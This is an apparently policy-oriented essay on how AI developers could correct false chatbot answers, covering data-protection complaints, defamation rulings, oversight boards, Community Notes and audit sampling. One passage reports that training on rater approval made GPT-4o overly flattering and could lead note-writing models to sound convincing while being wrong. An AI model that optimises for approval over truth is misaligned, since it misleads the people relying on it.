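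In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI, in Austria, based on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. ChatGPT had repeatedly got a public figure's birthday wrong, and OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data. The group replied, in effect, that a company shouldn't use a system to produce information about people if the system can't meet the law's requirements.

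The second complaint, which noyb made to Norway's regulator in March 2025, was about ChatGPT telling Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

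noyb is right that a legal duty doesn't disappear because a product makes it inconvenient. But adjusting the model is a poor choice of remedy, because such repairs are unreliable. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data as such, and that people's rights therefore concern what the system receives and produces. If regulators accept this view, a developer could comply by supplying the correct fact through retrieval, and OpenAI's answer to the first complaint would be much less convincing.

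In 2024 a task force of European regulators concluded that a general warning that chatbots make mistakes is helpful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take the answers as fact. The Georgia court in the Walters case drew nearly the opposite conclusion from ChatGPT's warnings.

Italy's regulator obtained the first practical change when it stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country in spring 2023. Before the service could return, OpenAI had to let people ask it to correct false data about them, or to erase the data if correction was technically impossible. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The fine was mainly for the use of personal data in training, poor information for users and missing age checks, so the annulment doesn't settle whether OpenAI has to correct false answers, although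 it does reduce what regulators have achieved so far.

The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell every recipient of the old version, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a chatbot's users count as recipients, a developer would have to notify everyone who had received the false answer, which newspapers seldom do when they correct an error. Regulators don't appear to have tested this, and a developer would no doubt argue that searching millions of private chats is disproportionate and intrusive.

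The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so LG München I couldn't apply it to the publishers. The court also found that under the EU's AI Act, the publishers could only complain to a supervisory authority.

### Can a court order a public correction?

The Munich injunction stops Google from repeating the accusations but doesn't require it to withdraw them. Someone who read the overview in January and decided never to buy a book from the shop would learn nothing from the order. Deleting the accusations from an index or a model wouldn't inform that person either.

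The publishers had asked only for the accusations to stop. German law also lets people sue for the retraction of a false factual claim that continues to harm them. But courts rarely order a retraction in urgent proceedings, so the publishers would probably need to bring a full case to get one.

English law has a better tool in the Defamation Act 2013. A court that rules for the claimant can order the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, and can settle the wording if the parties don't agree. A judge could, for example, order a search company to show the summary to people who search for the claimant's name. Getting such an order requires a lawsuit, which few people can afford.

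In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech makes it very difficult to order a correction. Courts generally don't force a losing defendant to retract, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them.

Several European countries have a legal right of reply. In Germany, someone affected by a factual claim in a newspaper can make the paper print their own version, usually without first proving that the claim was false. Skipping that proof makes the process fast, but readers get two competing accounts and no finding about which is true. The German rules cover the press, broadcasters and websites with journalistic content, and Google would probably deny that AI Overviews are journalism. The Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, but that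 doesn't settle whether they count as journalism.

### Errors about nobody in particular

All these laws depend on somebody having a personal stake in the error, and with most false answers nobody does. If Copilot names the wrong Pope, nobody is likely to have a claim. The laws also give historians little help, because the dead can't normally be libelled and the GDPR covers only the living.

Even people physically harmed after trusting false information have struggled to make its publisher pay. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper's health column that had recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five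 hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. But their preamble excludes information. A chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine could count as faulty software or merely as a source of wrong information, and courts will have to decide which.

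Companies can more easily be held liable to their own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. He had relied on that answer when he bought his tickets, and the airline was responsible for the information its website gave about its own fares. Someone who gets the same wrong answer from a general chatbot has a much weaker claim against the chatbot's developer.

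The law therefore gives developers the strongest reason to correct errors that damage the reputation of people who can afford lawyers. A false accusation against an activist can cost a developer millions, but it may pay nothing for telling a patient the wrong dose if the patient never connects the mistake with the chatbot.

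## Can correction keep up with automated output?

The law leaves most corrections to developers, who could probably afford to investigate every complaint they receive. But users are likely to report so few false answers that resolving every complaint would still leave almost all errors uncorrected. To correct more, developers would have to group similar errors and look for the ones nobody reports.

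### How many complaints?

Suppose an AI system gives a billion factual answers a day and 1% of them are wrong enough to mislead someone about something that matters. That makes 10 million wrong answers a day. If users report one in 10,000 of them, the developer gets 1,000 complaints a day. At two hours each, these take 2,000 hours, a day's work for 250 people. Complaints also arrive at weekends and staff take holidays, so the developer would need to employ roughly 400 people.

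These are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change. "Staff" means full-time reviewers at work on a given day.

| Assumptions | Wrong answers a day | Complaints a day | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.1% of answers wrong | 1 million | 100 | 25 |
| Users report one error in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Ten minutes per complaint | 10 million | 1,000 | 21 |
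| 6.85 billion answers a day | 68.5 million | 6,850 | 1,700 |
| 6.85 billion answers a day, 9% wrong | 616 million | 61,600 | 15,400 |

The last two rows are a rough guess at the scale of Google's AI Overviews. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The New York Times had the AI start-up Oumi test the overviews with 4,326 searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 91% of the answers were accurate with Google's newer model, and estimates that Google produces 225 billion false summaries a year. Since 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion, that estimate implies that an overview appears on about half of all searches.

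The error rate in everyday use is probably lower than 9%. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI designed to be difficult, whereas many people use Google just to find a website. Some of the errors Oumi counted may also have been harmless. But even at a 1% error rate, Google would give 68.5 million wrong answers a day.

The estimate of two hours per complaint has some support. ADR Center settles disputes between social media companies and their users, and its price list, *Service Fees*, defines a basic case as one that needs no more than two hours of professional work. A wrong date might take five minutes to check, while a case like Ashley MacIsaac's could take days because somebody has to establish that a conviction doesn't exist.

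The reporting rate is the least certain number. In Scott Maier's later newspaper surveys, about one in ten of the sources who found errors told the paper. Those sources knew the facts first-hand, while most chatbot users ask because they don't know the answer. Following an answer's links may not show users whether it is true, because more than half of the accurate answers in Oumi's test linked to pages that didn't fully support them. If chatbot users did report one error in ten, the starting case would produce a million complaints a day and need 250,000 staff.

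A company that produces a billion answers a day can afford 400 people to handle 1,000 complaints a day, although that volume would match the British press council's entire 2025 intake within a week. But those people would examine only 1,000 of each day's 10 million errors. Hiring more of them wouldn't help unless more users complained.

### Half a million appeals, 65 decisions

Social media companies have faced a similar volume of disputes for years. Most of these disputes are about whether a post breaks a company's rules, which is often a matter of judgement, so the companies' experience is more useful for handling large numbers of complaints than for establishing facts.

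Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the board picked its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to the board if they think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024 and 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals.

Meta's Oversight Board offers almost nobody a remedy. It chooses cases that raise wider problems, and its influence comes mainly from its recommendations. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post, but it only has to respond publicly within 60 days to recommendations about its rules and systems.

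One recommendation can affect far more posts than the board could examine. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people, and the word led to more removals than any other. Meta narrowed the rule after the board objected, and the board's data team then found that widely viewed posts containing the word had increased by 19.5%. The team compared two periods, so events in the Middle East may explain part of the increase.

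Published information shows that Meta fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations the board had made by then and partly implemented another 47, about a third of the total. The board gives a more generous figure of 74%, which includes recommendations that Meta is working on or says it already follows.

#### Who pays the board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta chose the first co-chairs and, together with them, the first members. The board now finds its own candidates, and members serve fixed terms. The best newspaper ombudsmen had much the same protections, which also left the company free to decline to pay for another critic, even though it couldn't dismiss the one it had.

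In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year, and sources said it was referring fewer cases. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta has committed enough money to keep the board going through 2028 and will continue to refer difficult cases. The new funding was $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, compared with a $30 million top-up in 2024.

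It isn't clear that Meta is punishing the board. Meta is cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure, and it provided the new money even though the board had recently criticised its approach to fact-checking. But a body that depends on one company's budget is vulnerable whatever the company's motive. The board also needs Meta to answer its questions, and admits in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that it never gets as much access as it would like. The board had hoped other social media companies would set up something similar, but after five years none had.

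An AI developer could use such a board to settle policy questions, such as how much evidence its system should need before it repeats an accusation against a named person. The developer would still need another way to handle the complaints.

### Europe's paid dispute bodies

The European Union went further and gave its social media users a right to outside review. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, which fully took effect in February 2024, they can take a dispute with a platform to a private body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays at most a nominal fee. The platform pays the rest, and the body can't charge it more than the procedure costs, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs.

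Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin has one of the largest caseloads of the bodies whose figures are available. Before it opened, it planned to charge platforms €95 per case and users €5, according to ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum*. Users now pay nothing. At €95 each, 1,000 complaints a day would cost a developer about €35 million a year.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about half of them eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of the decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent it the post or account in question. When it did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

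People are more likely to dispute bad decisions, so this rate doesn't mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. It also depends heavily on the subject. When users complained that a platform had left up hate speech, the centre sided with them in 70% of the cases it reviewed, compared with 31% for misinformation. The centre checks whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether a post is true, so a platform with weak rules on misinformation can win a case while leaving a false claim online.

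Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but they don't have to obey the decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok acted in line with User Rights' decisions in almost 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. User Rights is a German dispute body, and some of the paper's writers work there. In one of the Appeals Centre's cases, someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say things about the war in Ukraine. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026.

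Critics have also questioned the centre's independence. Its start-up money, about €15 million, came from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta had funded. Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns* describes the objections. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), replied in effect that Meta has no hold over the centre because the grant was irrevocable and couldn't be renewed. The results support the regulator, as the centre disagreed with Instagram, which Meta owns, in 71% of the cases it reviewed about posts left online. The fees may bias the centre towards users. Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay for each case, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business.

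Platforms' own appeals systems make nearly all the corrections. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through these systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The Appeals Centre had received just over 30,000 disputes by June 2026, according to its chief executive, Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. An outside body can check how well a company handles complaints but can't replace the company's own process.

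Article 21 covers platforms that publish their users' posts, so it probably doesn't let anyone dispute a chatbot's own answer. If a developer submitted to a similar body, the default decisions suggest that it would have to keep a record of each disputed answer and hand it over. The complainant could supply a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake, as Google complained when people mocked its early AI Overviews.

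### Letting the crowd decide

Another response to volume is to let users write the corrections. In the Community Notes system on the social network X, volunteers can propose a short note, with sources, to go under a misleading post. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead uses software that tries to explain every rating with a formula:

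predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. The software infers f_u, the rater's position on a scale, from their past ratings, and the scale turns out to match the political left and right fairly closely. The note's slant on this scale is f_n. The approval that slant can't explain is i_n, and X shows a note only if i_n is high enough.

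Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ + i_u is 0.5 for every rater, and raters sit at either −1 (left) or +1 (right). If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, a slant of −0.5 explains all the ratings, so i_n is 0 and the note stays hidden, even if nine in ten raters are on the left. If both sides rate another note 1, its slant is 0 and its i_n is 0.5. The real software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

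#### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that appear seem to be accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report that researchers checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject, though, because there are plenty of authoritative sources to link to. The paper also cites a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% once a note was attached.

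Speed is a bigger problem. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed seven months of X's data and found that notes which got a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, not counting the time before someone wrote the note. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg analysis in which a false or misleading post went about 14 hours without a note, by which time most of its eventual viewers had already seen it. About one note in four also disappeared after X published it.

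Coverage is also poor. In Purnell's data, X showed only 8.9% of the notes that people wrote. Most of the rest never got enough ratings, and some got plenty but from only one side. This is a serious weakness for correcting factual errors, because X may never show a note on a false claim that one political camp wants to believe.

#### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, and it labels those notes as AI-written. The plan came from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed that AI could help write notes as long as only people rated them. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

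X's own team runs the largest AI writer, which uses versions of the company's Grok model to research and draft notes. It discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed and deletes proposed notes whose first few ratings are bad. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no human had proposed one.

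An outside test also favoured AI. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Individual raters preferred the AI notes, by about ten percentage points among politically neutral raters and by less towards both extremes. This advantage almost vanished for posts about AI-generated content. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI had usually started later because it had to wait for users to flag a post.

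None of this shows that the AI notes were more accurate, because raters judged whether a note was helpful. X trained one of its note-writing models on what raters had liked before. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o overly flattering, and a model trained to please raters could similarly learn to write notes that sound convincing even if they are wrong. This is harder when notes must convince raters on both political sides, but that requirement doesn't help when both sides believe the same error.

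A false note can also do harm even if it is never approved. In October 2025 a draft note claimed that an MSNBC video of a huge protest in Boston was from 2017. It never won approval, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

Indicator is concerned that a handful of people now control a system meant to draw on a crowd, although contributions were never very even. It had earlier found that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose among the notes submitted.

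Community Notes would be hard to apply to chatbots, because strangers can't rate an answer that one person saw in a private chat. It could work for AI Overviews on popular searches. It would have done little for MacIsaac, since most raters would have known nothing about him except what they had read on Google.

X's method of controlling its AI writers would be easier to borrow. A new AI account must pass quality checks on 50 trial notes before any of its notes go to raters. After that, its daily limit depends on its success rate minus its rejection rate. At 10% it can submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it can submit 500. An AI developer could set similar limits for anyone who uses software to send complaints. Such limits would have helped IPSO with the flood of AI-written letters about Misan Harriman, although people complaining about false statements about themselves shouldn't have to earn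 the right to complain.

### One decision for many errors

Ruling on each case separately suits newspapers better than AI systems, which can repeat one mistake in thousands of answers. Meta has had a similar problem with its image banks. When a reviewer decides that a picture breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then removes every copy anyone posts. In 2022 the Oversight Board found that Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, so one reviewer's error led to a great many wrongful removals.

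Deciding each appeal about the cartoon separately would not have stopped the bank from removing more copies. The board told Meta to watch for pictures that were often restored on appeal and to take them out of the bank quickly. Meta then built a tool that detects spikes in wrongful removals.

An AI developer could handle classes of error in much the same way. It should publicly correct each false claim, such as MacIsaac's supposed convictions, because readers need to know what is true about that person. It also needs to make a technical fix when errors share a cause, such as confusing people with the same surname, because this may prevent false claims about people who have never complained.

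The work could go in this order:

1. Reduce each complaint to the claim it disputes, and match it with earlier complaints about that claim.
2. Check the claim once, using the evidence from all the complaints.
3. Ask the system about the claim in many different ways, to see how often the error appears and in which products.
4. Look for the cause, and test whether it produces other false claims.
5. Publish one correction and send it to everyone who complained.

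Grouping complaints about the same false claim would save a lot of work. Suppose an institution receives 1,000 complaints a day. Investigating each one separately for two hours would take 250 people working eight-hour days. If the complaints concern only 50 false claims, sorting them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and investigating each claim for ten hours would take 500, so 73 people could do both. Grouping would save nothing if every complaint were about a different claim, which may well be the case for obscure errors.

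The main danger is grouping too many complaints together. Two men with the same name may both complain that an AI system calls them criminals, and one of them may have a conviction. A reviewer would have to check each claim separately even if the same fault produced both.

#### Which errors first

A developer with more error classes than reviewers has to rank the classes. One way is to multiply the number of people who probably saw an error by the harm it would do to someone who believed it. A wrong film release date that a million people saw might then rank below a wrong liver test range that 5,000 saw.

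This ranking would still put MacIsaac near the bottom, since few people search for a fiddler, even though he lost a concert because of the false summary. Serious accusations against named people and dangerous medical errors should therefore get human review, however few people have seen them.

Counting complaints is a poor substitute for estimating exposure. X's data suggest that a developer who waited for several reports would miss many errors and find others late. Miller and colleagues describe how X sorts posts for its AI note writers by how strongly users have signalled doubt. The strictest list, which requires several requests for a note, had 428 posts a day and included 24% of the posts that got a successful human-written note. Half of its posts were already more than ten hours old. The widest list required only one hint, such as a user asking Grok whether a post was true. It had about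 24,400 posts a day, included 73% of the posts with successful human-written notes, and picked up half of its posts within about three hours.

Chatbot users give similar hints when they reply "that's wrong" or "are you sure?" These replies are weak evidence, since the user may be mistaken. But they must far outnumber formal complaints, and software could search them for claims that many people dispute.

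### Checking a random sample

Complaints and doubtful replies can't reveal errors that everybody believes. To find those, a developer has to check answers that nobody has questioned. It can have people verify a random sample of all the answers its system produced in a month.

The sample can be surprisingly small. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the number of answers needed is about

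n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the error rate p is 1% and the margin of error d is 0.2 percentage points, the sample size n is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 answers. Reviewers would probably find about 95 errors, and could conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so the same sample size works for a million answers or a billion. At half an hour per answer, 27 people could check 9,500 answers in a month.

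Halving the margin of error requires a sample four times as large. Measuring improvement is also harder than measuring a single rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its error rate from 1% to 0.8%, a developer would have to check about 35,000 answers before the change and another 35,000 after it.

Rare but dangerous errors need a different sample. If reviewers found no life-threatening advice in 9,500 answers, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300,000 answers a day in the starting case. The developer should take extra samples of answers to medical questions and answers that accuse people of crimes, and report the error rates for each group separately.

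Who picks the test questions matters more than how many there are. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between October 2025 and February 2026. Oumi's 4,326 searches are enough to estimate accuracy on SimpleQA to within about 0.9 points and to show that this rise wasn't due to chance. But a bigger test with the same kind of questions would be no more informative about what people really ask Google, and only Google can draw a random sample of real searches.

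An outside auditor should choose the sample, because a developer could otherwise leave out awkward topics. Privacy is the main obstacle, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The developer could remove identifying details first, or use only chats from people who agree to share them. These people may ask different questions from everyone else, so the second option gives a less reliable estimate.

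Reviewers' mistakes can also distort an audit's results. If 1% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch all of them but mark 1% of the correct answers as wrong, they will report an error rate of about 2%. A second reviewer should therefore recheck every supposed error, which takes little work when there are only a couple of hundred.

### Can AI systems check each other?

People can't check a billion answers a day, but another AI system could, and it could do so before users see them. Catching an error then is better than correcting it later. The two main difficulties are false alarms and errors that both systems make.

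Even a good checker would raise many false alarms, because most answers are right. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. In the starting case, it would flag 9 million errors a day along with 49.5 million correct answers, so only about 15% of its flags would be justified. If the developer blocked every flagged answer, it would block more than five correct answers for every wrong one. The developer could still use the flags to choose which answers get a second, slower check.

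A checker is less likely to notice errors it shares with the system it checks. If it misses 10% of errors at random, it reduces 10 million wrong answers to 1 million. But if it makes the same mistake on half of them, it will pass all 5 million of those plus 10% of the rest, or 5.5 million in total. Grok had this problem when it reviewed its own suggestions for Grokipedia. Using a larger model won't necessarily help, since the largest models in Gracia's test of corrected EU laws did no better than the smallest. A model from another company may have been trained on many of the same web pages.

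A checker is more useful if it has evidence that the first system lacked, such as a list of retracted papers or the developer's own corrections. It can also compare an answer with the pages the answer cites, which doesn't require having the correct answer. The Munich court thought Google could have caught the false accusations against two publishers this way. But a checker that rejected every answer its links don't fully support would, on Oumi's figures, reject more than half of the correct ones. It should instead look for contradictions and for signs that a page is about somebody else.

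Human reviewers also make mistakes, and several reviewers can make the same one. In a case from Nigeria, three Meta moderators reviewed a video of men who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. All three left it up, although it showed the men's faces and broke four of Meta's rules. But people are better than AI systems at finding evidence that isn't online. A reviewer can phone a court to ask whether a man has a conviction, or ask a hospital which reference range its laboratory uses.

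Software should sort and check the answers first, and people should decide serious or disputed cases. People should also regularly check a random sample of the answers the software passed, because it won't flag an error that it shares with the AI system that wrote the answer.

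## What would a public corrections system at an AI developer consist of?

A developer that grouped its errors and checked random samples would still have to decide who judges disputed answers and how much to make public. No AI company appears to have built a complete corrections system, but most of the parts exist somewhere. The most practical design is a public log kept by the developer and an ombudsman who can publish findings about it. A law could require both without having officials decide which statements are true.

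### What people have proposed

*Truthful AI* (2021), one of the earliest proposals, by Owain Evans and colleagues, suggests holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", roughly statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Some institutions would certify systems before release, and others would judge particular statements afterwards. Neither would have to determine whether a system meant to deceive anyone.

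Certification before release could hardly have protected Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, because nobody would have thought to test what a search engine said about him. Judging statements after release works better for errors like that one. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that judges can only assess whether a statement seems credible to them, so developers would train their systems to be credible instead of truthful. This is a serious problem for certification, since a developer can train for the test. It matters less when someone investigates a single claim and publishes the evidence, because others can check it.

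Other proposals would give the public statistics. Gary Marcus and others complained early on, in *Communications of the ACM*, that reports of chatbot errors were scattered and that researchers couldn't see whatever OpenAI had collected. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for regular reports from companies in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each kind of harmful output, including wrong medical advice and defamation, a company would explain how it detects the problem, how often it occurs and how well the safeguards work. But someone who had asked a chatbot about a medicine and been given the wrong dose would learn only how common such errors are, not that their own answer was wrong.

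Detailed plans for a public editor at an AI company are harder to find. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former policy official at Twitter, came fairly close in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI companies have a news problem* (2024). She wanted AI companies to hire journalists, give them real influence, and tell the public how the companies decide which news sources to trust. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) suggests putting a "Complaint Oversight Officer" on the team that builds a system, and giving people a way to complain directly and get an answer. The officer's job would be much the same as that of Greg Brock at The New York Times, who handled corrections but whose role didn't include criticising the paper.

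Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, want independent overseers who apply outside standards and give reasons for their decisions, according to Lawfare. Such oversight would help more with policy than with individual false answers.

### What the attorneys general asked for

The most detailed official request came on 9 December 2025, in a letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It came from 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). Their main concern was chatbots that harm children or encourage people's delusions. But the Attorneys General (2025) defined a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which would cover a wrong date for a battle.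 Among other things, they asked the companies to:

- log incidents publicly, with the measures taken to correct them
- publish a timeline for responding, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful outputs
- allow independent audits that state and federal regulators can review
- let outside researchers test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval
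- name the executives responsible
- recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs

A company that did all this would go well beyond current practice, but gaps would remain. The attorneys general asked for statistics on complaints about flattery but not about false answers. They didn't explain how a company should find the users to notify. They also asked for complaint channels for users, which might leave out someone like MacIsaac, who wasn't complaining as a user.

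The letter itself has no legal force, but its signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing state laws. According to the Connecticut Attorney General, they asked companies for meetings and for commitments by 16 January 2026. No company appears to have publicly accepted the list. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) notes that, within days of the letter, President Trump issued an order to override state AI legislation.

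### Four options and what they might cost

The table compares four institutions and lists which of the five jobs of a corrections system each would do.

| Option | Powers | Who pays | Cost a year | Likely failure | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's log | Repair errors, publish corrections | Developer | $18 million | Embarrassing errors stay out | All five, but the developer judges itself |
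| Ombudsman | See the files, publish findings | Developer, in advance | $1.5 million | Developer ignores the findings | Receive appeals, decide, learn |
| Industry council | Rule on appeals, order published corrections | Member companies | $6 million | Large companies don't join | Receive appeals, decide, tell |
| Body created by statute | Audit, require records and notices, fine | Taxpayers or a levy | $24 million | Political pressure | Learn, and make developers repair and tell |

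The costs are rough estimates that assume each employee costs $150,000 a year and works 1,800 hours. For the log, a developer that receives 1,000 complaints a day about 50 false claims needs about 118 employees to keep 73 at work each day, plus the engineers who make the repairs. The ombudsman has an office of ten. The council hears 2% of one such developer's complaints, or 20 a day, and spends ten hours on each. The statutory body checks 9,500 answers a month at each of five companies and spends half an hour on each.

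A larger institution could cost far more. Meta has given its Oversight Board $280 million over five years, according to PC Gamer's *Meta-funded regulator for AI disinformation on Meta's platform comes under fire*. That averages $56 million a year for a board that decided 65 cases in 2024, though the money also pays for its research and recommendations.

### A log that the developer keeps

Only the developer has the stored chats and can repair its system, so any corrections system has to start with the developer. The weakness is that the developer chooses what to publish. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI's blog posts about mental health on these grounds, arguing that occasional posts with measures the company picked don't let anyone judge whether harm is declining. A public log of corrections needs a fixed rule for what to include, such as every confirmed error that could affect someone's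 health, safety, money or reputation. An outsider could then review a random sample of the complaints the developer rejected and count how many deserved an entry.

The developer would also need to decide who the log is for. Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rotterdam's auditors couldn't tell whom their city's register was meant to inform. Such registers tend to disclose too little or to be too technical for most residents. Ombudsmen and campaign groups are better placed to use them. A corrections log could start each entry with two plain sentences for the public and put the test results below for specialists. Even a log with few readers may lead the developer to review its own systems, as compiling the registers did for Dutch officials.

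Company lawyers will object that a claimant can use an entry in court as an admission. The best reply is that the parties often aren't disputing whether the statement was false. Robby Starbuck's case against Google, for example, is largely about fault. Dealing with a complaint should also look better to a judge than ignoring it. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, although that rule doesn't necessarily cover an admission published with the repair.

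This reply is inadequate for an error that hurt many people. Each of them could learn from the log that they may have a claim, however the entry is worded. Legislators could reduce the problem by extending newspapers' retraction statutes to AI developers. Until they do, lawyers will have a sound reason to advise against publishing the most important entries, though that advice would serve the company rather than the people it harmed.

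### An ombudsman with guaranteed publication

An ombudsman would take complaints from people who disagree with the developer's decision, and could also open an investigation without a complaint. The office would need to see complaint files, rerun old versions of the model and find out which pages the software had retrieved, which outside critics cannot do. It would publish its findings on the same site as the log, without needing the company's approval. The protections that worked best for newspaper ombudsmen, above all a fixed term and money paid in advance, would also suit this office.

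Ten people can't review 1,000 complaints a day, so the ombudsman would mostly look for faults in how the developer handles complaints. An organisation can publish its ombudsman's criticism and carry on as before, as NPR's managers did. The contract could require the developer to answer publicly within 60 days, as Meta must answer its Oversight Board, but the developer's answer could still be no.

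Politically disputed facts would be harder to handle. Suppose two governments give different death tolls for the same battle. The ombudsman can't determine which is right, but can establish that a chatbot misquoted one government or presented that government's figure as undisputed. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the finding should be "unresolved", and the chatbot should give both figures with their sources.

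Even if every correction is accurate, the choice of cases could be biased, for example if all the corrected errors had helped the same party. To let a fair-minded critic check for this, the ombudsman could publish the number of complaints refused on each topic and compare the corrections log with a random sample of errors. This wouldn't persuade people who reject the evidence itself, and there is no adequate reply to them.

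### An industry complaint council

A council would do for several developers what IPSO does for newspapers. Chatbots from different companies often draw on the same web pages and may make the same mistake, so a person could complain once and get a ruling that every member had to act on, which a press council doesn't offer. The council could require each company to publish the ruling in its log and report how its own system answers the question that led to the mistake.

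The council would fail if the largest companies stayed out or wrote rules that kept it from examining anything serious. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a different body, which would publish judgements on who really controls AI companies. Sensibly, that body would dissolve and announce why if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. The same clause would prevent a complaint council that no company had joined from surviving for years as supposed evidence that the industry was regulating itself.

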